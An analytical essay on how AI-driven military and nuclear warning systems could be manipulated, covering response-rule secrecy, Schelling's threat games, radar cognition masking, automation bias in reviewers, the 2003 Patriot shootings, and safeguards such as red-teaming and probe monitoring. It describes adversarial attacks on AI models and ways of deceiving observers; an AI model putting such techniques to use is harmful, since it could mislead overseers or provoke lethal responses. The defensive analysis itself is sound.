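The argument is less reassuring about states that lack this confidence. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that automation might tempt, calls Russia's interest in nuclear-armed drones "a large caveat", and suggests that autocrats may trust software more than their own officers. A secure state might also lose confidence if AI made its submarines and mobile missiles easier to track. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon, because a mobile launcher that has been found can still move before a missile arrives, and sensors in the sea have limited power and poor communications. His argument also concerns what states choose to automate in their nuclear forces, so it does not rule out a false report from an ordinary intelligence program, which even a very secure state might adopt without thinking of it as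 nuclear.

Kunertova writes that military AI's vulnerabilities are not fundamentally new compared with existing cyber risks, but that interference has graver consequences once an alliance depends on the software to see and decide. She considers people the weakest part of the system, because they fall for deceptive messages and lose skills they stop using. Past incidents give her some support, since the 1979 alarm came from ordinary test software and the Pakistani hoax needed only a phone. McDonnell and colleagues, by contrast, write that AI could create new ways to attack nuclear operations, such as corrupting its training data. They and Kunertova may mostly mean different things by "new". But if an attacker can mislead a program by slightly changing what it observes, as Dabholkar and colleagues did with their command agent, protecting the computer from intruders won't be enough.

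Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continues, for example on protecting NC3 from cyberattack. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. These priorities are reassuring about the direct route to a nuclear decision, but Shanahan expects AI to influence nuclear decisions unnoticed through planning and intelligence analysis, so progress in those areas could increase the indirect danger.

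### Facts, incentives and secrets

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. The same month, Mishra and Reiner wrote that AI had been integral to nuclear operations for decades and that its integration was gaining momentum. They count hand-written warning rules as AI, which explains part of the difference, but they also cite the Strategic Command testimony about bringing machine learning into nuclear systems. Someone with access to the systems could settle this by listing what each program does, and could also find out how automatic Perimeter is.

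Another factual question is when officers trust software too much. Horowitz expects too much trust early in a technology's life, then too little, and finally a realistic level. Johnson cites research that shows nearly the reverse pattern. If Horowitz is right, a manipulator's best opportunity comes soon after an armed force adopts a system. Researchers could test this with ordinary officers and unclassified software, though perhaps not under the stress of a nuclear alert.

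Horowitz and the more worried writers disagree mainly about incentives. Both accept that warning software could fail or that an adversary could deceive it, but they differ on whether governments will rely on it anyway. An inspection today would not settle that, because a government that feels secure now may not in ten years. The argument about time also depends partly on incentives. If software detected a launch three minutes sooner, leaders could use those minutes to check the warning or to fire earlier. Pledges of human control, such as the one the United States and China made in 2024, do not determine which they will choose.

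Because of secrecy, outsiders don't know how often warning software gives false alarms, how often officers overrule it, or whether a model's summary has ever reached a nuclear planning meeting. McDonnell and colleagues found very little in authoritative Chinese sources about AI in China's nuclear forces. In the United States, the details of a third false alarm in the spring of 1980 were still classified in 2012. Manipulation may also be missing from the record because investigators didn't recognise it. Kunertova warns that interference in complex AI systems can be hard to tell from an ordinary failure, and NORAD never fully explained how the test attack reached its screens.

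Official statements made soon after an incident are a poor substitute for access. According to the National Security Archive, sources told the New York Times in November 1979 that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. But if Gates is right, Brzezinski had been about to wake the president. Brown's report to Carter was not fully cleared for release until 2013.

The same secrecy hinders a manipulator, who cannot buy a copy of NORAD's warning software to practice on. The intelligence software around NC3 is less protected in this way where it relies on commercial language models.

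## Should a state publish, hide or randomise its response rule?

A threat deters an opponent only if the opponent knows about it, but an opponent who knows exactly what triggers a response can provoke one deliberately or stop just short of the trigger. Suppose the imaginary warship's navy announces that its captains will fire at any unidentified aircraft less than 60 seconds away. Most pilots will keep their distance, but a hostile pilot learns that 61 seconds is safe, and anyone who wants the ship to fire learns which conditions to fake.

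The navy can ease the conflict by publishing only part of the rule. It can announce that it will defend its ships, which is the part that deters, and keep secret the speeds, distances and signals that its software treats as an attack. But if opponents doubt the threat, the navy may have to prove that the response works, and the proof can reveal what it was hiding. Thomas Schelling (1980), an economist who shaped the theory of nuclear threats, describes this dilemma in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A state that stations troops in a disputed area to prove it would fight there also shows the enemy where they are.

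### Commitment and chance

A state commits itself when it fixes its response in advance, so that the opponent must choose first, knowing what will follow. The payoffs below are invented, but the game has the same structure as one of Schelling's.

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1 |
| Attack, and the defender gives way | 1 | 0 |
| Attack, and the defender retaliates | −9 | −9 |

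Once an attack has happened, the defender does better by giving way than by retaliating. The attacker can work this out, so it attacks. If the defender has already bound itself to retaliate, for instance by handing the decision to a machine, the attacker gets −9 from attacking and 0 from holding back, so it does not attack.

Threats sometimes fail, though. The attacker may not have heard the threat, or may be one of the few who would attack anyway. Schelling's remedy is a fractional threat, in which the defender commits itself to retaliate with a probability π instead of with certainty. An attack then brings the attacker (1 − π) − 9π on average, which is below zero whenever π is more than one in ten. If the threat fails 20 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, it is worth this much to the defender:

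0.8 − 0.2 × 9 × π

If retaliation is certain, the result is −1, which is worse than making no threat. An 11 per cent chance of retaliation raises the result to 0.6, and the attacker still prefers not to attack.

Schelling also considers threats that are carried out even though the opponent has complied. Suppose a threat always deters attack, but has a probability q of being triggered when nobody has attacked. A threat of certain retaliation is then worth 1 − 10q, so it does more harm than good once q passes 10 per cent. Schelling had accidents in mind, but a manipulator can raise q on purpose, and is more likely to succeed if the defender has published the trigger to make the threat believable. A fractional threat loses less value from false triggers. If the chance of retaliation once triggered is 11 per cent, the threat is still worth 0.89 when q is 10 per cent.

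Few governments would announce odds, but a government can take steps that raise the risk of a war nobody has decided to start. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. In his example, a driver whose passenger has pulled a gun accelerates until a fatal crash becomes a real possibility, and refuses to slow down until the passenger throws the gun out of the window. The driver can't make this threat without putting himself at risk too.

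The idea still has supporters. A 2026 essay in *War Room*, the US Army War College's online journal, recommends it as a way to deter China from attacking Taiwan. But the threat is empty unless countries can slide into a major war inadvertently, an assumption that RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* identifies. If they can, a government that uses the threat makes it easier for a third party to start the war, because events can now trigger a war that previously required a decision.

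### Automatic nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, point out that most ways of making a nuclear threat credible still leave a person to decide whether to launch. Launching against an opponent who can retaliate would be irrational, so the opponent may not believe the threat. A computer would follow its program regardless of the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore predicted that people would take an automated nuclear threat more seriously and be more willing to back down.

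A test of this in Britain used a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirms that he has given the order. The table shows how the automated threat changed the answers.

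| | Public, 800 people (2023) | Public, about 1,060 people (2024) | 117 members of parliament (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO strikes | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for striking anyway | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

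In the first sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the threat Putin controlled. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported defying it, depending on the version. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Without it, the effect on support for a strike was too small to distinguish from chance.

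The politicians' answers don't fit the theory well. In the theory, automation makes people back down because it makes the threat more believable, but the politicians found both threats equally believable and were still less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment tested neither explanation. The nine-point difference is also only about ten people in a group of 117. Each politician read both versions, which may have revealed what the researchers were comparing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research to defend this design.

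A larger problem is that the scenario assumes the opponent knows the system is switched on. A real government would have to persuade its opponent of this. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a demonstration, or public and private statements, and think even partial belief might help. But a convincing demonstration could show outsiders what the system reacts to.

The threat in the scenario already reveals much about its trigger. Anyone who could make Russia's warning system register a NATO missile could start a nuclear war, a possibility the surveys did not cover. Schwartz and Horowitz do count hacking by someone who wants to set two enemies against each other as a known danger of automation. They also suggest that fear of an accident could help the state making the threat, because it gives the target another reason to back down. But an accident would also expose that state to retaliation.

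Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear strike. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry that a state could instead use automation to protect a conquest, as Russia does in their scenario. They note that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build a similar system for defence, but don't themselves recommend automated launch for anyone. The United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, and Russia has not. Outsiders can learn from such a commitment who will decide on a launch but not what would trigger one, so it is of little use to someone trying to manipulate the decision.

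### Facing a rival whose software is unknown

If a state hides how its software works, its opponents may become more cautious, or they may start probing to find out. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games from early 2023 in which a total of 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening its ally. CSIS divided the players at random into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of how much AI the rival used, while the other was told that the extent was unknown. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which CSIS had scripted to escalate over three rounds.

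In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, graded from 1 (mildest) to 6. The two groups did not differ significantly in overall strategy or in how strongly they responded. But the group facing unknown AI chose level 3 for 60 per cent of its responses, compared with 36 per cent in the other group, and chose level 1 less often. CSIS interprets the mid-level responses as probes of the rival's abilities and resolve. Some players who didn't know how much AI the rival used wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and ships to find out, but worried that the rival's software might misread this.

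By the third round, the rival had attacked bases, satellites and warning radars with conventional weapons. Players who knew about its AI favoured limited strikes. The others chose a significantly stronger conventional response, hoping that greater force would make up for what they didn't know. The groups' estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation did not differ significantly.

These results suggest that secrecy can attract the kind of probing that reveals a response rule, but they are weak evidence. The players discussed the crisis in groups, so a few persuasive people could have influenced everyone else's choices. Most comparisons found no difference, and a study with many comparisons and few players can produce one significant result by chance. CSIS calls for more observations and more players from outside the United States. The games also varied only what players knew about how much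 AI the rival used. No player knew the rival's thresholds, which a state could keep secret even if it revealed how much AI it used.

### A radar that hides its priorities

A state can also let outsiders watch its responses but try to make those responses misleading. Engineers call this inverse-inverse reinforcement learning because it counters inverse reinforcement learning. A radar using this method deliberately makes slightly worse choices, so that an outsider who applies Afriat's theorem to them learns less about its utility. Krishnamurthy explains that an adversary who knows the utility can predict the radar's behaviour and jam it more effectively.

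Radar 1 divided its time between two drones, choosing (1, 2) and then (2, 1). It passed Afriat's test easily, because each response would have cost 1.25 at the prices set for the other. Suppose its utility is a × b, the product of the two times.

To hide its utility, the radar could pick (1.3, 1.4) and then (1.4, 1.3). Both are within budget, and its score falls from 2 to 1.82, a loss of 9 per cent. Each response would cost only 1.025 at the other prices, so the record barely passes. If the radar moves a little further, to (1.4, 1.2) and then (1.2, 1.4), its score falls 16 per cent below the original 2, but the record fails and the outsider wrongly concludes that the radar has no fixed objective.

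Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Meta-Cognition*, simulated a harder case in which the outsider measures the radar's responses with some error and allows for it. The radar responds to 20 probes. Its program tries to keep its utility high while making the outsider's test reject the true utility, and a weight sets how much hiding matters. The following results are for a test designed to reject a real utility maximiser at most 5 per cent of the time.

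| Weight on hiding | Chance that the test rejects the true utility | Radar's loss of utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.05 |

The losses are in units of utility. Under the simulation's settings, a radar that always chose its best response would score about 1.17 per probe, so a loss of 0.043 is about 4 per cent if it is an average per probe, or 0.2 per cent if it is the total for all 20. The loss at the highest weight is smaller than the one above it, perhaps because the program searches for good responses by trial and error and doesn't always find the best ones. The radar lost more utility when hiding from a test that rejects more readily. With the limit on wrongful rejections at 20 per cent and the weight at its highest, the test always rejected the true utility, but the radar lost 0.4.

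The rejection figures probably overstate how confused an outsider would be. Pattanayak and colleagues calculated them for the radar's true utility alone, whereas an outsider would look for any utility that fits. The outsider might therefore find a wrong utility that fits and still conclude that the radar has an objective. That mistake could also help the radar, as long as the wrong utility gives wrong predictions.

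Hiding a utility can also make a response easier to predict. Pattanayak and colleagues note that as the weight on hiding grows without limit, the radar gives the same response every time. Similarly, just before the record starts to fail in the two-drone example, the radar picks (1.33, 1.33) whatever the prices. An outsider learns very little about its priorities from this but can predict its next response perfectly. That may be enough for someone who wants to provoke a particular response.

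Related work extends the method but keeps its main limitation. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the radar hides its strategy by slightly exceeding its own resource limits, and in simulation a small excess made the outsider's estimate much less accurate. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022) adapts the approach to outsiders who use other learning methods, but leaves open how to handle an adversary who knows the radar is masking its behaviour. Such an adversary might discount responses that only just pass the test, or use new probes that increase the radar's losses from hiding. All the measured losses come from simulations in which the outsider assumes the radar isn't masking its behaviour.

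### Tossing a coin against bait

An owner who responds at random doesn't need to hide the odds. Suppose a ship's crew faces an ambiguous incident, and the opponent chooses whether it is a real attack or bait. The table shows the owner's loss, which is also the opponent's gain, so the game is zero-sum.

| | Real attack | Bait |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | 0 | 4 |
| Hold | 10 | 0 |

If the crew always responds, an opponent who knows this sends bait, and the owner loses 4. If the crew always holds, the opponent attacks, and the owner loses 10. Now let the crew respond with probability p. The expected loss is 10 × (1 − p) against a real attack and 4 × p against bait. The owner wants the larger of the two to be as small as possible, which happens when they are equal:

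10 × (1 − p) = 4 × p, so p = 5/7

The owner then loses about 2.86 on average, whichever option the opponent chooses. Publishing the odds does no harm, because the opponent can't use them to do better. John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a mixture like this one.

The result of each draw has to stay secret, though. An opponent who could see it in advance would send bait whenever the crew was going to respond and attack whenever it was going to hold. The average loss would be

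5/7 × 4 + 2/7 × 10 = 5.71

which is worse than always responding. Schelling warns that the machinery of choice, and any preparations that follow from the draw, must stay out of the reach of the opponent's intelligence service. A crew that powers up its missiles only when the draw says "respond" has given the result away.

The owner must also estimate the losses correctly. If the owner actually loses 40 by holding against a real attack but still responds five times in seven, it will lose 11.4 on average to an opponent who attacks. Always responding would limit the loss to 4.

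A language model whose advice changes from one run to the next is no substitute for a deliberately randomised response rule. Nobody has set the odds of each recommendation to match what the state stands to lose, and an opponent may be able to shift those odds by changing the model's input.

### Why the coin fails in a nuclear crisis

The calculation assumes that whatever hurts the owner helps the opponent. If instead a response to a false incident started a nuclear war in which each side lost 1,000, and the other numbers stayed the same, the same method would have the owner respond to about one in every 100 incidents. That rate would protect the owner against an opponent who wants the worst possible outcome for it, but this opponent would also suffer the war and so has no reason to send bait. False incidents would still come from faulty sensors, stray aircraft and perhaps third parties. Over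 50 of them, an owner who responds 1 per cent of the time would have a 39 per cent chance of starting the war.

Schelling gives randomisation a different purpose in games like this, where the players share an interest in avoiding disaster. A state usually wants its opponent to predict its response correctly. A fractional threat uses chance to reduce a threat that would otherwise be excessive, and the opponent has to know roughly how large the risk is. If the state keeps the odds secret, the opponent may underestimate them and attack, or overestimate them and panic.

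A randomised response rule could make both sides more afraid of a surprise attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow, even between rational sides, because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. A rival that knows a random draw could launch missiles at it has one more reason to consider striking first, and the state using the rule has to allow for that.

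Using force at random would also be hard to defend legally and politically. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one, and a random draw provides no information about an unidentified aircraft. A state that claims self-defence must also show that force was necessary. The government would have to explain to the families of a dead crew why their ship held fire when force was necessary, or to another country why the ship shot down its airliner when it wasn't. A fixed rule also leads to mistakes, but an officer can give the reasons for it.

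These objections mostly do not apply when a state randomises something other than whether to use force. Schelling gives the example of a limited war in which a state makes clear what limits it will observe and, within them, varies its aircraft sorties at random so that the enemy learns less. Syrian commanders in 1982 could have randomly varied the routes and timing of their fighters over the Bekaa Valley, and Israeli pilots would have found it harder to know where to wait.

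## What protects a response rule from being turned against its owner?

Hiding or randomising a response rule makes it harder to learn, but some outsiders will learn it anyway. The owner then has to make misleading inputs harder to produce or stop the response after one gets through. The most familiar safeguard, requiring a person to approve the software's recommendations, can only do the second.

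### The person who approves

A reviewer protects the owner only by rejecting manipulated recommendations more often than sound ones. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how well people resist recommendations that are simply wrong. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to judge whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets then usually received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, from a nine-country survey that used the same task in 2022.

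In the easier rounds, which participants could answer by looking carefully at the picture, the public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These figures seem to count every easy trial with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Someone who could corrupt the advice would care more about the rates for trials with wrong advice, which were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, AI background and other differences.

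The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which probably exaggerates their distrust. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of trials suggests that many who "rejected" correct advice had already given the same answer. Real crews do sometimes reject good advice, though. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew, under extreme stress, rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down in 1988.

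The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but the experiment can't show that their training caused it. They were volunteers looking at pictures, and nobody could die if they were wrong. The experiment also didn't test whether people fail to act when software gives no warning, which is the failure an adversary would want to cause when trying to get an attack past a warning system. And the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials, against 4.6). Relying more on tested software is sensible when errors are accidental, but it is less helpful against manipulation, because a system can pass extensive tests on ordinary data and still fail on doctored data.

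Knowing a little about AI may make a reviewer easier to influence. In the full survey of 9,000 adults reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) estimated that people with the least AI background changed their answers 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. These figures include changes that improved answers, so they measure reliance on the software, not error.

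A reviewer's trust also depends on the software's past accuracy. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more errors of this kind with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, argue that an adversary could exploit such changes in trust. But people who notice several errors stop relying on the software, and corrupting it then achieves nothing. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, more frequent interference was not always more effective. They also searched 9,275 papers on deceiving AI models and found only nine that dealt seriously with the people who use them. Their automated filter may have missed some, but there is little evidence on how reviewers cope with deliberate deception.

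A reviewer's access to the underlying evidence may matter more than their scepticism. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 recommendations rest on forged data. One officer sees only a summary page, which looks the same whether or not the data is forged, and she rejects 40 per cent of the recommendations for unrelated reasons. On average she approves 54 sound recommendations and 6 forged ones, so a tenth of what she approves is still forged. A second officer can check the radar data or intercepted message behind each summary. If he rejects nine in ten of the forged recommendations and one in twenty of the sound ones, he approves about 86 sound ones and one forged one. The officials who halted the boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026 could also look behind the report, and they acted only after finding out how the analyst had produced it.

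### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, traces the automatic mode's logic to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and a computer is more likely to mistake one object for another.

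During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing two British crew members and an American pilot, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The software had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

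That procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but during the campaign the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries mistakenly fired at two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties, but these were two of the 11 targets they fired at believing them to be missiles. When real attacks are rare, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about a large share of the targets it identifies as missiles.

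After the first shooting, commanders tried to add a human check before launch by putting the launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired and shot down the F/A-18.

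No enemy created that false track, but an enemy who had done so would have met the same safeguards, all of which existed on paper. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since in both shootings the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Kahn and colleagues similarly say of their own results that if an organisation's procedures call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, and choosing less gullible officers won't fix the problem.

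The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes the main human failure as a loss of "effective control", meaning that operators no longer decided whether to shoot. Training remains a weak point elsewhere. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that after the Navy shot down one of its own jets, Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

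### Sensors that one forger cannot fool together

Independent sensors make the misleading input harder to produce. As the toy warning rule showed, extra sensors add little protection if one forger can fake them all. Fooling both a satellite and a radar is harder than fooling two radars of the same model, which may both accept the same false echo.

The owner has to decide how many sensors must agree before an alarm is raised. Suppose there are three sensors, and each detects 95 per cent of real attacks, independently of the others. The table compares three rules.

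| Alarm requires | Real attacks detected | Detected with one sensor jammed | Sensors a forger must fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 1 |
| Any two | 99.3% | 90.3% | 2 |
| All three | 85.7% | 0% | 3 |

Requiring a warning from all three sensors gives the best protection against a faked attack, but an adversary planning a real one then has to jam only one sensor to prevent a response. Requiring two out of three is a reasonable compromise if the owner can't tell which kind of adversary to expect. It also makes a jammed sensor less dangerous, as long as the crew notice the jamming and don't treat the missing warning as evidence that there is no attack.

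Patriot crews had little outside evidence to check against. The radio system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the Defense Science Board found that the links for combining tracks from different sensors were "simply not there". A battery could be "very much alone" and have difficulty reaching even its headquarters.

More links would have helped, but they can spread an error, as NORAD's did in 1979. Combining the data while letting reviewers see the separate feeds is probably safest.

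AI could help with some of these checks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Another proposal would compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Both should reduce accidental alarms, but a forger who knows what a launch looks like would try to copy those same features, so neither can replace a sensor of a different kind.

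### Pauses and ceilings

A pause before the response can prevent it by allowing time for better evidence to arrive, but automation is most useful when there is little time to pause. Hawley writes that intercepting a short-range ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to control each step, and a ship's last-defense gun may have only seconds to respond.

In the second Patriot shooting, a pause failed in another way. The standby order delayed the shot, but when the delay ended, the missile fired without a further decision. A better design would return the launchers to ready in semi-automatic mode, so that someone would still have to authorise the shot. The owner must also consider what an enemy could do during the pause, especially if its length is predictable.

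A ceiling on what the software may do alone is less exposed to that problem, because it permits an immediate but limited response. In the earlier example of a drone spiral, B started with 10 drones, A's software sent 1.5 for every one it saw, and B's sent 0.8. If A's software can't put up more than 20 without an officer's approval, A reaches that ceiling in the third round, B answers with 16, and the numbers stop rising. A can end the spiral this way without B's cooperation or any knowledge of B's rule.

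The ceiling has drawbacks too. An enemy who learns it can send more drones than 20 can handle and attack while A's officers are deciding whether to launch more. The officers may also approve every request, in which case the ceiling only briefly delays a larger launch. And it limits only the size of each response, so a single drone could still shoot down an airliner.

Financial markets have a stronger safeguard. The five-second pause that stopped the fall in US share futures in 2010 worked because every order passed through the exchange's computers. They could halt all traders at once, so nobody lost ground by stopping. An exchange can also cancel a bad trade afterwards, which is impossible with a missile strike.

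Two enemies have no shared authority that can halt both sides' automated systems, as a stock exchange can halt trading. If A halts its drones and B doesn't, B can move unopposed, and A can't see whether B's software has stopped or is waiting. Each might agree to pause if it were sure the other would, but that certainty is hard to get during a fight. They could agree on a halt beforehand, perhaps triggered by a call between their headquarters, but each would still have to carry it out and trust the other to do the same. An outsider able to imitate the call might switch off both defences.

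### Testing by hostile teams

Before using a system, its owner can hire a team to try to learn its response rule and mislead it with false inputs, then correct the weaknesses the team finds. The team should follow each attack through to its outcome, because the CyberStrike experiments showed that a false input can help the system it was meant to mislead.

A team's failure to manipulate the rule is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that similar attempts would succeed less than about 1 per cent of the time. But a cleverer adversary may try something quite different, as the one that beat the Go program KataGo did.

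A known weakness can go unfixed. By the mid-1980s, Hawley and his colleagues had concluded that Patriot's automatic mode wasn't suitable against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode. Hawley wrote a paper on the danger in 1992 and urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, but without success. Exercises had also exposed the faulty identification radio many times before 2003. The Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that there had never been enough support to repair it properly.

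CNAS warns that competition may lead a state to cut testing short because it expects its rivals to do so, and that this pressure has historically been greatest just before and during wars. Manipulation is also most dangerous then. A system that passed its tests in peacetime may by then have new software, different data and less experienced crews.

Robust training adds misleading inputs to the examples a model learns from, to try to make those inputs ineffective. It can work well against attacks the trainers already know, but in the robot and Go experiments, newly trained adversaries beat the retrained programs. An owner should therefore expect to repeat the training for as long as the system is in service, and to retest the whole system each time in case the new training has caused faults elsewhere.

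### Watching for probes

Monitoring could make it harder for an adversary to learn the rule. If the same drone keeps approaching a border at slightly different speeds, someone may be measuring the threshold for a response, and the owner can change it before the measurements become useful. Agahi describes AI software that searches sensor readings for unusual patterns to find broken equipment, and a similar approach might help detect this kind of probing.

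Most unusual flights will be innocent. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft cross a border each month, five of them probes, and that a detector flags 80 per cent of probes and 2 per cent of other flights. It will flag about four probes and 20 ordinary flights, so about five out of six alerts will be false. That error rate is tolerable if an alert only leads the owner to record the flight or adjust a threshold, but treating every alert as a hostile act would be reckless. The owner should also avoid reacting visibly, because the prober could learn from a reaction which flights looked suspicious.

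An adversary can make probes look ordinary by making them routine, as Israel's slow drones probably became over the Bekaa Valley. Monitoring at the border also can't detect someone rehearsing on a commercial language model.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House at the time, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he wouldn't call this an agreement, but he counted it as a success that both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence. He also said the statement was much simpler than the 2022 American commitment to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use.

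The difference matters because a manipulator can succeed without taking the decision away from a person. Suppose only a president can order a launch, and a program has summarised forged reports of an enemy preparing to attack. If he believes the summary and gives the order, the manipulation has worked even though both governments have kept a pledge of human control. The broader American wording also covers the people who prepare the summary, but they can comply with it and still be deceived.

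The statement was never meant to keep AI out of nuclear warning. Chris McGuire, another former US official on the same programme, said that reading it as "no AI in NC3" is profoundly wrong. He expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning and wants the restriction to apply to the decision to use the weapons. His position is defensible if the software detects launches better than older methods do, but it leaves a large part of the information the president sees outside the pledge.

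The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which about sixty states have endorsed, comes closer to addressing the problem of bad advice. One clause asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The West Point results partly support this, but Patriot's crews were trained to trust the machine. Even a well-trained and sceptical officer can't detect forged data without seeing it.

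Agreements about incidents might help after something has gone wrong. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model, which would create a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. If a drone then behaved strangely, the other side could use the forum to ask whether a commander had ordered it. Rules on close approaches could also make routine probing less common. Negotiators would have to be careful, because a state that explains which approaches its software treats as threatening reveals part of its response rule.

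After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Such a channel could expose a third party's forgery if officials used it before responding. It would also need a secure way to confirm who was speaking, to prevent a repeat of the 2008 hoax call to Pakistan's president.

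### Checking a model without giving it away

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors used a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Experts from either side could check the result, and the test didn't help the inspectors defeat the missile. No comparable instrument exists for an AI model. Researchers can study a model's weights, but they can't yet draw conclusions about its behaviour that experts everywhere would accept.

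Inspectors could test the model by running it, but this would give them the black-box access that a manipulator wants. If it never recommends a nuclear strike in 1,000 crisis scenarios, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would do so in fewer than about 3 out of 1,000 similar cases. They would also have 1,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. In Behzadan and Hsu's pole-balancing game, attacks based on that many observations misled one agent fairly often but hardly affected another. A military model would be much harder to copy, but inspectors from a rival nuclear power would have good reason to try.

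The two states could ask a neutral organisation to run the tests and announce only whether the model had passed. They would have to trust it not to leak the results, and to choose scenarios that resemble a real crisis. It would also need a way to confirm that the tested model was the one in use, since the owner could install another version the next day. Vaddi notes that making the 2024 statement meaningful would require understanding how each country is integrating AI into its military, which both keep secret.

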